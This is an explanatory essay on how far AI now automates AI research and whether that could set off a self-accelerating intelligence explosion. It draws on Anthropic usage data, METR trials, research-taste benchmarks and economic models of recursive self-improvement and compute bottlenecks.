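AI companies now also use general coding agents for much of their everyday work. Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, published figures on this in *When AI builds itself* in June 2026. Claude wrote more than 80% of the code added to Anthropic's codebase in May 2026, up from a low single-digit percentage before February 2025. The typical engineer added eight times as much code a day in the second quarter of 2026 as in 2024.

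Anthropic says the eightfold figure almost certainly overstates the gain in productivity, because it measures the quantity of code and not its quality. Human review of the code has also become a bottleneck. In March 2026 the company asked 130 of its research staff how much they produced with Claude Mythos Preview compared with what they would have produced without AI, on projects they would have done anyway. The median answer was about four times as much. Anthropic thinks the true increase was somewhat lower.

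In 2025 METR, a nonprofit that measures what AI systems can do, ran a trial with 16 experienced developers working on open-source projects they knew well. METR randomly chose which tasks they could use AI on. The developers took 19% longer when they could use AI, but afterwards believed it had made them about 20% faster. The tools have changed so much since then that the trial is weak evidence about the speed of work in 2026. But it is still a reason to distrust people's estimates of how much AI speeds them up, including those from Anthropic's staff.

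Tests with a fixed goal don't depend on anyone's impression. Anthropic gives each new model some code that trains a small AI model and tells it to make the code run as fast as possible without breaking it. Claude Opus 4 averaged about a 3-fold speedup in May 2025, and Mythos Preview reached about 52-fold in April 2026. A skilled person needs four to eight hours to reach 4-fold. The company warns that the speedup depends on how inefficient the starting code is, and warns against expecting similar speedups in real training. AlphaEvolve's 1% improvement came from code that experts had already optimised, so it's probably a better guide to how much faster real training can still get.

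A more open-ended experiment gave a team of Claude agents a problem in AI safety, which was how to use a weak model to supervise a stronger one. The floor was the weak supervisor's own performance. The ceiling was the performance of the strong model after training on correct answers. The measure of success was

share of the gap recovered = (score − floor) / (ceiling − floor).

Two human researchers recovered about 23% of the gap in roughly a week. The agents recovered 97%, using 800 hours of combined working time and about $18,000 of computing. If the floor were 60% and the ceiling 80%, for example, the humans' score would be 64.6% and the agents' 79.4%.

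The agents proposed the hypotheses, designed every experiment and wrote the code themselves. But they had about ten times as much working time as the two researchers, if the researchers worked normal hours. People also chose the problem and wrote the scoring rubric. The result didn't transfer cleanly to production-scale models, and the agents may have found methods that suited the small test setting better than the underlying problem.

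### Research taste

The remaining human advantage is supposed to be research taste, the judgement of which problems and experiments are worth pursuing and which results to trust. Anthropic tested part of this using records of research sessions. It found 129 moments where a researcher had taken an unproductive detour, showed models the work up to that point, and had them propose the next step. Another copy of Claude, which could see how the session turned out, compared each proposal with what the researcher had done. It rated the proposal better 51% of the time for the best model of November 2025 and 64% of the time for Mythos Preview in April 2026.

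Anthropic picked those moments because the researcher's choice was weak, which favours the models. On 127 other moments, where the researcher had made a strong choice, the judge preferred the models' proposals only about 20% of the time. If both rates hold in general, a model would win more than half of all comparisons only if at least 68% of researchers' choices were weak. That seems unlikely for Anthropic's staff. The rise from 51% to 64% in five months is better evidence that the models are improving than that they match the researchers.

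More recent models do better on a different test, *TasteVal* (Jaffe and Sherburn, 2026), which measures how well models design experiments and draw conclusions from them once someone else has chosen the problem. In each of eight tasks resembling real AI research, the model decides what to try, and a separate coding agent runs the experiments and reports back. The agent is the same for every model, so a model's own coding skill doesn't affect its score. The score is a multiplier on computing power, so a model that matches a human expert's result with half the computing power for experiments gets a 2.

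Jaffe and Sherburn recruited 24 experts and compared the models with the best human attempt on each task. Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 scored 2.3 and cost about a thirtieth as much per run as the experts did on average. The 95% confidence interval runs from 1.15 to 4.37, so the model was probably better than the experts, but the size of its lead is very uncertain.

The multiplier of the best models has doubled about every three months since December 2025, after doubling every 14 months before that. But performance measured by final scores on the tasks has kept doubling about every 14.6 months, with no such acceleration. Both can be true if extra computing improves scores less and less on these tasks, because a small rise in the final score would then be equivalent to a large increase in computing. Whether progress has suddenly accelerated therefore depends on which measure matters more for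 real research.

Models look weaker at choosing which research problems to work on. Anthropic's TASTE benchmark (August 2026) contains 92 pairs of AI safety research proposals, each labeled with the proposal that experienced researchers preferred. Claude Fable 5 agreed with the labels 60% of the time, where guessing would give 50%. Anthropic reports 77% for human researchers. But the benchmark measures agreement with people, not whether the preferred proposals lead to better research, so a model with better judgment than the researchers would lose points when it disagreed with them.

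### Above and below human level at once

The best current AI systems are better than human experts at speeding up code, as measured by a fixed test, and Jaffe and Sherburn's evidence suggests they are also better at designing experiments for a given problem. But they are worse at deciding which problems to work on, and Anthropic reports that "large performance gaps persist" in choosing goals for both engineering and research.

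Someone who designs better experiments than the best of several experts usually also has a good idea of which problems are worth the effort. These systems can have the first skill without the second, so "human level" describes them poorly. Their research ability is below human level only in the sense that they can't yet do the whole job as well as a good researcher.

Yudkowsky doubted that research skill could come without a general mind. He was partly right, since the systems that do this work are general models that can also write essays and answer medical questions. But AI systems haven't acquired all the abilities needed for research at the same time. They first became able to do the parts of AI research that resemble programming, where a computer can check the result, and AI was already contributing to its own development while people were still choosing the problems.

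## Can partly automated AI research keep accelerating itself?

AI progress can sustain its own acceleration only if each improvement speeds up later research by more than enough to offset the growing difficulty of finding the next one. Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues (2026), in *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*, express this as a product that has to exceed 1:

return to research × gain in research effort per unit of AI capability × gain in capability from better algorithms > 1

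The return to research is the growth rate of algorithmic efficiency divided by the growth rate of research effort. Algorithmic efficiency rises when developers need less computing power to train a model of a given ability. Research effort combines human labour with the computing power used to run experiments and AI researchers. Cunningham and colleagues assume that efficiency and effort each triple every year, which makes the return 1.

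They measure capability on the Epoch Capabilities Index, which puts results from many benchmarks on one scale. Doubling the computing power used for training has typically added about 4.5 points, and they assume that doubling algorithmic efficiency adds the same. This makes the last term about 6.5 (4.5 divided by the natural logarithm of 2). The condition becomes 1 × x × 6.5 > 1, so x has to be above about 0.15, which means each extra point on the index has to raise research effort by roughly 15%. Claude Opus 4.8 scores one point more than Opus 4.7, so Anthropic would have met the condition if switching models had made its research roughly 15% more productive.

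The actual gain seems to have been smaller. Opus 4.8 scores 16 points more than Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which came out in February 2025, when there was no clear evidence that AI made engineers faster. Anthropic's staff later reported a fourfold uplift, which is probably an overestimate. If that is the gain over those 16 points, x is ln 4 / 16, or about 0.09, since sixteen successive gains of 9% multiply to about four.

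The whole product is then about 0.56, below the threshold of 1. It works much like k, the multiplication factor in Yudkowsky's chain reaction. If the numbers of people and chips grew steadily, a loop of that strength would eventually make progress about 1/(1 − 0.56), or 2.3, times as fast as it would be without the loop. But progress would slow down if that growth stopped.

The effect has probably been getting stronger. The 9% is an average over 16 points, and if the first eight points had added nothing, the last eight would have added about 0.17 each, which is above the threshold. But the uplift applies to people's work, which is only part of research effort, and correcting for that lowers the estimate.

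The threshold is uncertain too. Cunningham and colleagues list one estimate in which algorithmic efficiency grows tenfold a year instead of threefold. If research effort still triples, the return to research rises to 2.1 and the threshold falls to about 0.07, so the loop would already be self-sustaining. But research effort may also be growing faster than they assume, which would raise the threshold. OpenAI reported in July 2026 that the share of its research computing devoted to internal coding agents had grown 100-fold in six months. The calculation is good evidence that the loop isn't far from the threshold, but weaker evidence about which side it is on.

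### The work left to people

Suppose AI does 80% of the work on a research project instantly, and people do the other 20% at their usual speed. The project takes a fifth as long, so the speed-up is at most 5-fold, however good the AI is. If AI does 99% of the work, the limit is 100-fold. In general, if AI does a fraction a of the work, the limit is 1/(1 − a).

Most of the possible speed-up therefore comes at the end. Automating the first 80% of the work multiplies the pace of research by at most 5, and automating the next 19 percentage points can multiply it by another 20. This is why many forecasters date the start of the acceleration from near-full automation. *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?* (Chan, Winter and colleagues, 2026) cites Anthropic's report that AI did 26% of the company's research and development work with only high-level human supervision in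 August 2026, up from 1% in March. If AI gave no help with the other 74%, automating that 26% would multiply the pace of research by at most 1.35.

But AI research may be able to keep accelerating itself even if people still do some of the work. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (Tadepalli, 2026) models research in which people always do some of the tasks, though a shrinking share. In the model, the number of researchers and the number of chips stay fixed, but progress can still keep accelerating if two things improve fast enough.

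Tadepalli estimates the share of tasks AI can do from METR's time horizon, which is the length of task, measured by how long a skilled person takes, that an AI completes half the time. He estimates that each doubling of the horizon automates about 60% of the work that still requires people. If people were doing 20% of the work, one doubling would leave them 8% and another would leave them 3.2%. The limit on the speed-up would rise from 5 times to 12.5 times, then to about 31 times. His main calculation gives higher limits because it lets plentiful work on some tasks partly make up for scarce work on others.

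The other limit is how much research an AI does per unit of computing power. A fixed stock of chips can run only so many AI researchers, and giving them more kinds of task leaves fewer for each. For research to keep accelerating, efficiency therefore has to double at least once each time cumulative research effort doubles. Tadepalli's central estimate is that it doubles 1.07 times, which is barely enough. The corresponding figure for the limit set by human work is 3.45, which leaves a much larger margin.

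Both figures are uncertain, so Tadepalli drew 200,000 combinations of plausible inputs, and both conditions held in 49% of them. He warns against reading this as the probability of a software intelligence explosion because the data are too poor. The model also leaves out limits on computing power for experiments, which could stop the process on their own.

This result is consistent with the lower figure from Cunningham and colleagues, who estimate how strong the loop has been so far. Tadepalli asks what happens eventually if past trends continue and the human share keeps shrinking. A loop that is too weak today could become self-sustaining before AI can do the whole job. A 2026 working paper by Davidson, Halperin and others, which Chan and colleagues summarise, reaches a related conclusion for software and hardware together: fast enough automation could in principle set off an explosion even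 while some tasks remain hard to automate.

### When forecasters expect full automation

In his 2024 essay series *Situational Awareness*, the former OpenAI researcher Leopold Aschenbrenner argued that AI could plausibly do an AI researcher's job by 2027. He thought huge numbers of copies might then make a decade of algorithmic progress in a year. His case for this speedup starts from an automated researcher, so it is little help in judging what weaker systems could do.

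The scenario *AI 2027*, which Daniel Kokotajlo and colleagues published in April 2025, starts somewhat earlier. Its first big milestone, reached in March 2027, is a "superhuman coder", an AI that can do all the coding of an AI company's best engineers, but faster and more cheaply. This AI makes algorithmic progress several times faster, while people still supply much of the research taste. In December 2025 the group moved its forecast for full automation of coding several years later, largely because it now expected partial automation to speed up AI research less.

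Leaders of AI laboratories have also predicted dates, some of which have passed. In March 2025 Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, said AI would be writing 90% of code in three to six months and might be writing essentially all of it in a year. Even at Anthropic, the share in May 2026 was "more than 80%", so his forecast was slightly too early.

Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, said in October 2025 that the company aimed to have an automated "research intern" by September 2026 and a true automated AI researcher by March 2028. The first deadline has passed, and whether OpenAI met it depends on what counts as an intern. Its GPT-6 Astra model, released in September 2026, still failed some research debugging tasks that experienced researchers can finish in hours or days. In May 2026, Anthropic co-founder Jack Clark estimated a 60% chance that an AI system could build its own successor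 autonomously by the end of 2028. Altman and Clark know more than outsiders about unreleased systems, but they also raise money on the prospect of such systems.

### Forethought's case for an explosion

Daniel Eth and Tom Davidson's 2025 Forethought report assumes full automation and a roughly fixed stock of chips, so extra research labour comes only from better software. Whether progress then accelerates depends on r, the number of times software quality doubles when cumulative research effort doubles. Progress speeds up if r is above 1, because each doubling of quality adds more than enough research labour to produce the next doubling in the same time, and slows down if r is below 1.

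Eth and Davidson put r between 1 and 4. Davidson and Houlden's later Forethought model, in *How quick and big would a software intelligence explosion be?*, also accounts for the limits of software and the effort wasted when many researchers work in parallel. It uses a central value of 1.2 for r and a range from 0.4 to 3.6.

AI could do the work of a very large number of researchers. Chan and colleagues estimate that OpenAI has enough computing power to generate about 10 trillion tokens (pieces of text) a day. If an AI uses about 500,000 tokens to do a researcher's daily work, that is equivalent to 20 million researchers. This assumes that expert-level AI would need about as much computing power to run as current systems, and the true number could be ten times higher or lower.

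They also work out how fast progress might accelerate. Suppose software efficiency first takes 4.5 months to double, and each later doubling takes 76% as long as the one before. The second doubling then takes 3.4 months and the third takes 2.6. After about 17 months, progress is more than ten times as fast as at the start. Progress that would have taken a year at the original pace would then take about five weeks.

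The 76% comes from estimates by Anson Ho and Parker Whitfill of Epoch AI, an organisation that studies trends in AI. Their central values of r for three areas of AI research range from 1.2 to 1.9, but the 90% intervals for two of the areas extend well below 1. They measure research labour by counting people who publish papers, a rough proxy for the labour inside a company. Ho and Whitfill warn in *The software intelligence explosion debate needs experiments* that the debate rests on shakier data and assumptions than most people realise. Ord (2026) shows in *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions* that even if r stays above 1, growth can approach a vertical asymptote only if the time per cycle shrinks towards zero fast enough.

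### Could a shortage of computing power stop it?

AI systems that do research need chips both to run and to test their ideas. If experiments and research labour are both essential, adding labour helps less and less once all the chips are in use.

Forethought's *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent a Software Intelligence Explosion?* applies a formula from economics in which a parameter, ρ, describes how well research labour and computing power can replace each other. A negative ρ means that neither can fully replace the other. With ρ at −0.2 and equal weight on the two inputs, unlimited research labour could make progress at most 0.5^(1/−0.2) = 2⁵ = 32 times faster. With ρ at −1, the limit is 2 times faster. A compute bottleneck could therefore rule out an explosion, or allow a 30-fold acceleration before it stops progress from speeding up further, depending on the value of ρ, which nobody has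 measured well.

One reply is that better software also reduces the compute each experiment needs, so the same chips can run more experiments. This works if researchers can learn what they need from experiments of a fixed size, but not if experiments have to grow along with the largest training runs.

Whitfill and Cheryl Wu used data from four AI companies in a 2025 paper to estimate how easily labour can replace computing power in AI research, and got opposite answers from two models. When they counted computing power directly, the elasticity of substitution was about 2.6, meaning labour could replace computing power fairly easily. When they measured computing power relative to the size of frontier models, the elasticity was close to zero, meaning extra labour could hardly replace it at all. If the second estimate is right, a software intelligence explosion isn't possible on their data.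 Chan and colleagues think the question is open, since small experiments may reveal little about frontier models, but researchers already extrapolate from some very small ones. Companies could help answer it by randomly varying how much labour and computing power their teams get and comparing the results, as Cunningham and colleagues suggest.

In *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (2025), Hans Gundlach and colleagues retrained older model designs with and without particular innovations and found that many gains depend on scale. The transformer, the design behind modern language models, helps a lot in large training runs but relatively little in small ones. Past algorithmic progress may therefore have depended on growing computing power. If so, estimates of r from that period would be too high for a world with a fixed stock of chips.

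Cunningham and colleagues give an extreme version in which capability equals training compute multiplied by the smaller of algorithm quality and training compute. With 100 units of compute, raising algorithm quality from 50 to 100 doubles capability from 5,000 to 10,000. Raising it to 200 adds nothing until the company gets more compute.

They also reply that researchers may have found algorithms that suit large training runs because growing computing power made those algorithms worth finding. AI researchers with a fixed stock of chips would have a reason to look for different ones. That's reasonable, but it assumes that good alternatives exist, and we can't tell from the historical record how many there are.

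### A loop that improves only some abilities

Neither the threshold condition nor r requires AI to get better at everything, because the loop needs only the abilities that improve algorithms. Cunningham and colleagues therefore distinguish narrow capabilities, which help with AI research, from broad ones, which matter for the wider economy. In a narrow acceleration, AI's ability to optimise AI systems improves faster and faster, but its other abilities don't accelerate.

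Differences in training data and feedback could make AI good enough at AI research to keep accelerating it, even while its general ability lagged behind. An AI that proposes faster training code can run it and find out within minutes whether it works, while one that proposes a drug may have to wait months for a laboratory result. Mathematics and software could also advance quickly while AI remained much less useful in messier kinds of work.

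The gap might not last, because a narrow system optimizing for benchmark scores could discover an algorithm that learns from far fewer examples, and that algorithm could improve the broad abilities too.

A narrow loop could also stop early, because AI may be able to improve only some parts of the process it depends on. Cunningham and colleagues call the result a "growth spurt". Suppose training a model has two stages that each cost $50 million, and AI can make only one of them cheaper. Repeatedly halving that stage's cost brings the total from $100 million to $75 million, then to $62.5 million, but never below $50 million. For a while, the falling cost might look like the start of an explosion. Some improvements also have a natural limit, since code that uses a chip at 50% of its capacity can become at most twice as efficient.

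METR found signs of such a limit in July 2026, when it had AI agents speed up the training of NanoGPT, a small language model. The agents found their first improvements cheaply, but progress roughly levelled off after a few thousand dollars of spending per run. Human work cost about $2,500 for each 1% of speed-up, and its returns declined much more slowly. The agents' curve comes from a single run on one small task, but it is consistent with a self-improvement loop that is strong while easy improvements last and then needs people again.

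### What researchers expect

Katja Grace and colleagues surveyed 2,778 AI researchers in 2023 for *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI*. One question was about the argument that if AI does nearly all research and development, a feedback loop will make technological progress more than ten times faster within five years. A majority of those who answered gave this argument at least about an even chance of being broadly right. But the question was only about nearly complete automation, so we can't tell from the answers what they thought about weaker systems.

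In a smaller METR study in August 2025, the typical expert gave a 20% chance that effective compute, which combines computing power and algorithmic efficiency, would be growing three times as fast by 2029. The superforecasters, people with strong records of prediction, gave 8%.

*AI Researchers' Views on Automating AI R&D and Intelligence Explosions* (2026) reports interviews with 25 researchers from leading AI companies and universities. Twenty of them named the automation of AI research as one of the most severe and urgent risks from AI. The interviewees generally expected AI to go from assisting with research to doing it autonomously, but disagreed about what would happen next. The academics were more sceptical of explosive growth than the company researchers. The interviews took place in August and September 2025, before most of the gains in coding and experiment design that AI companies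 reported in 2026.
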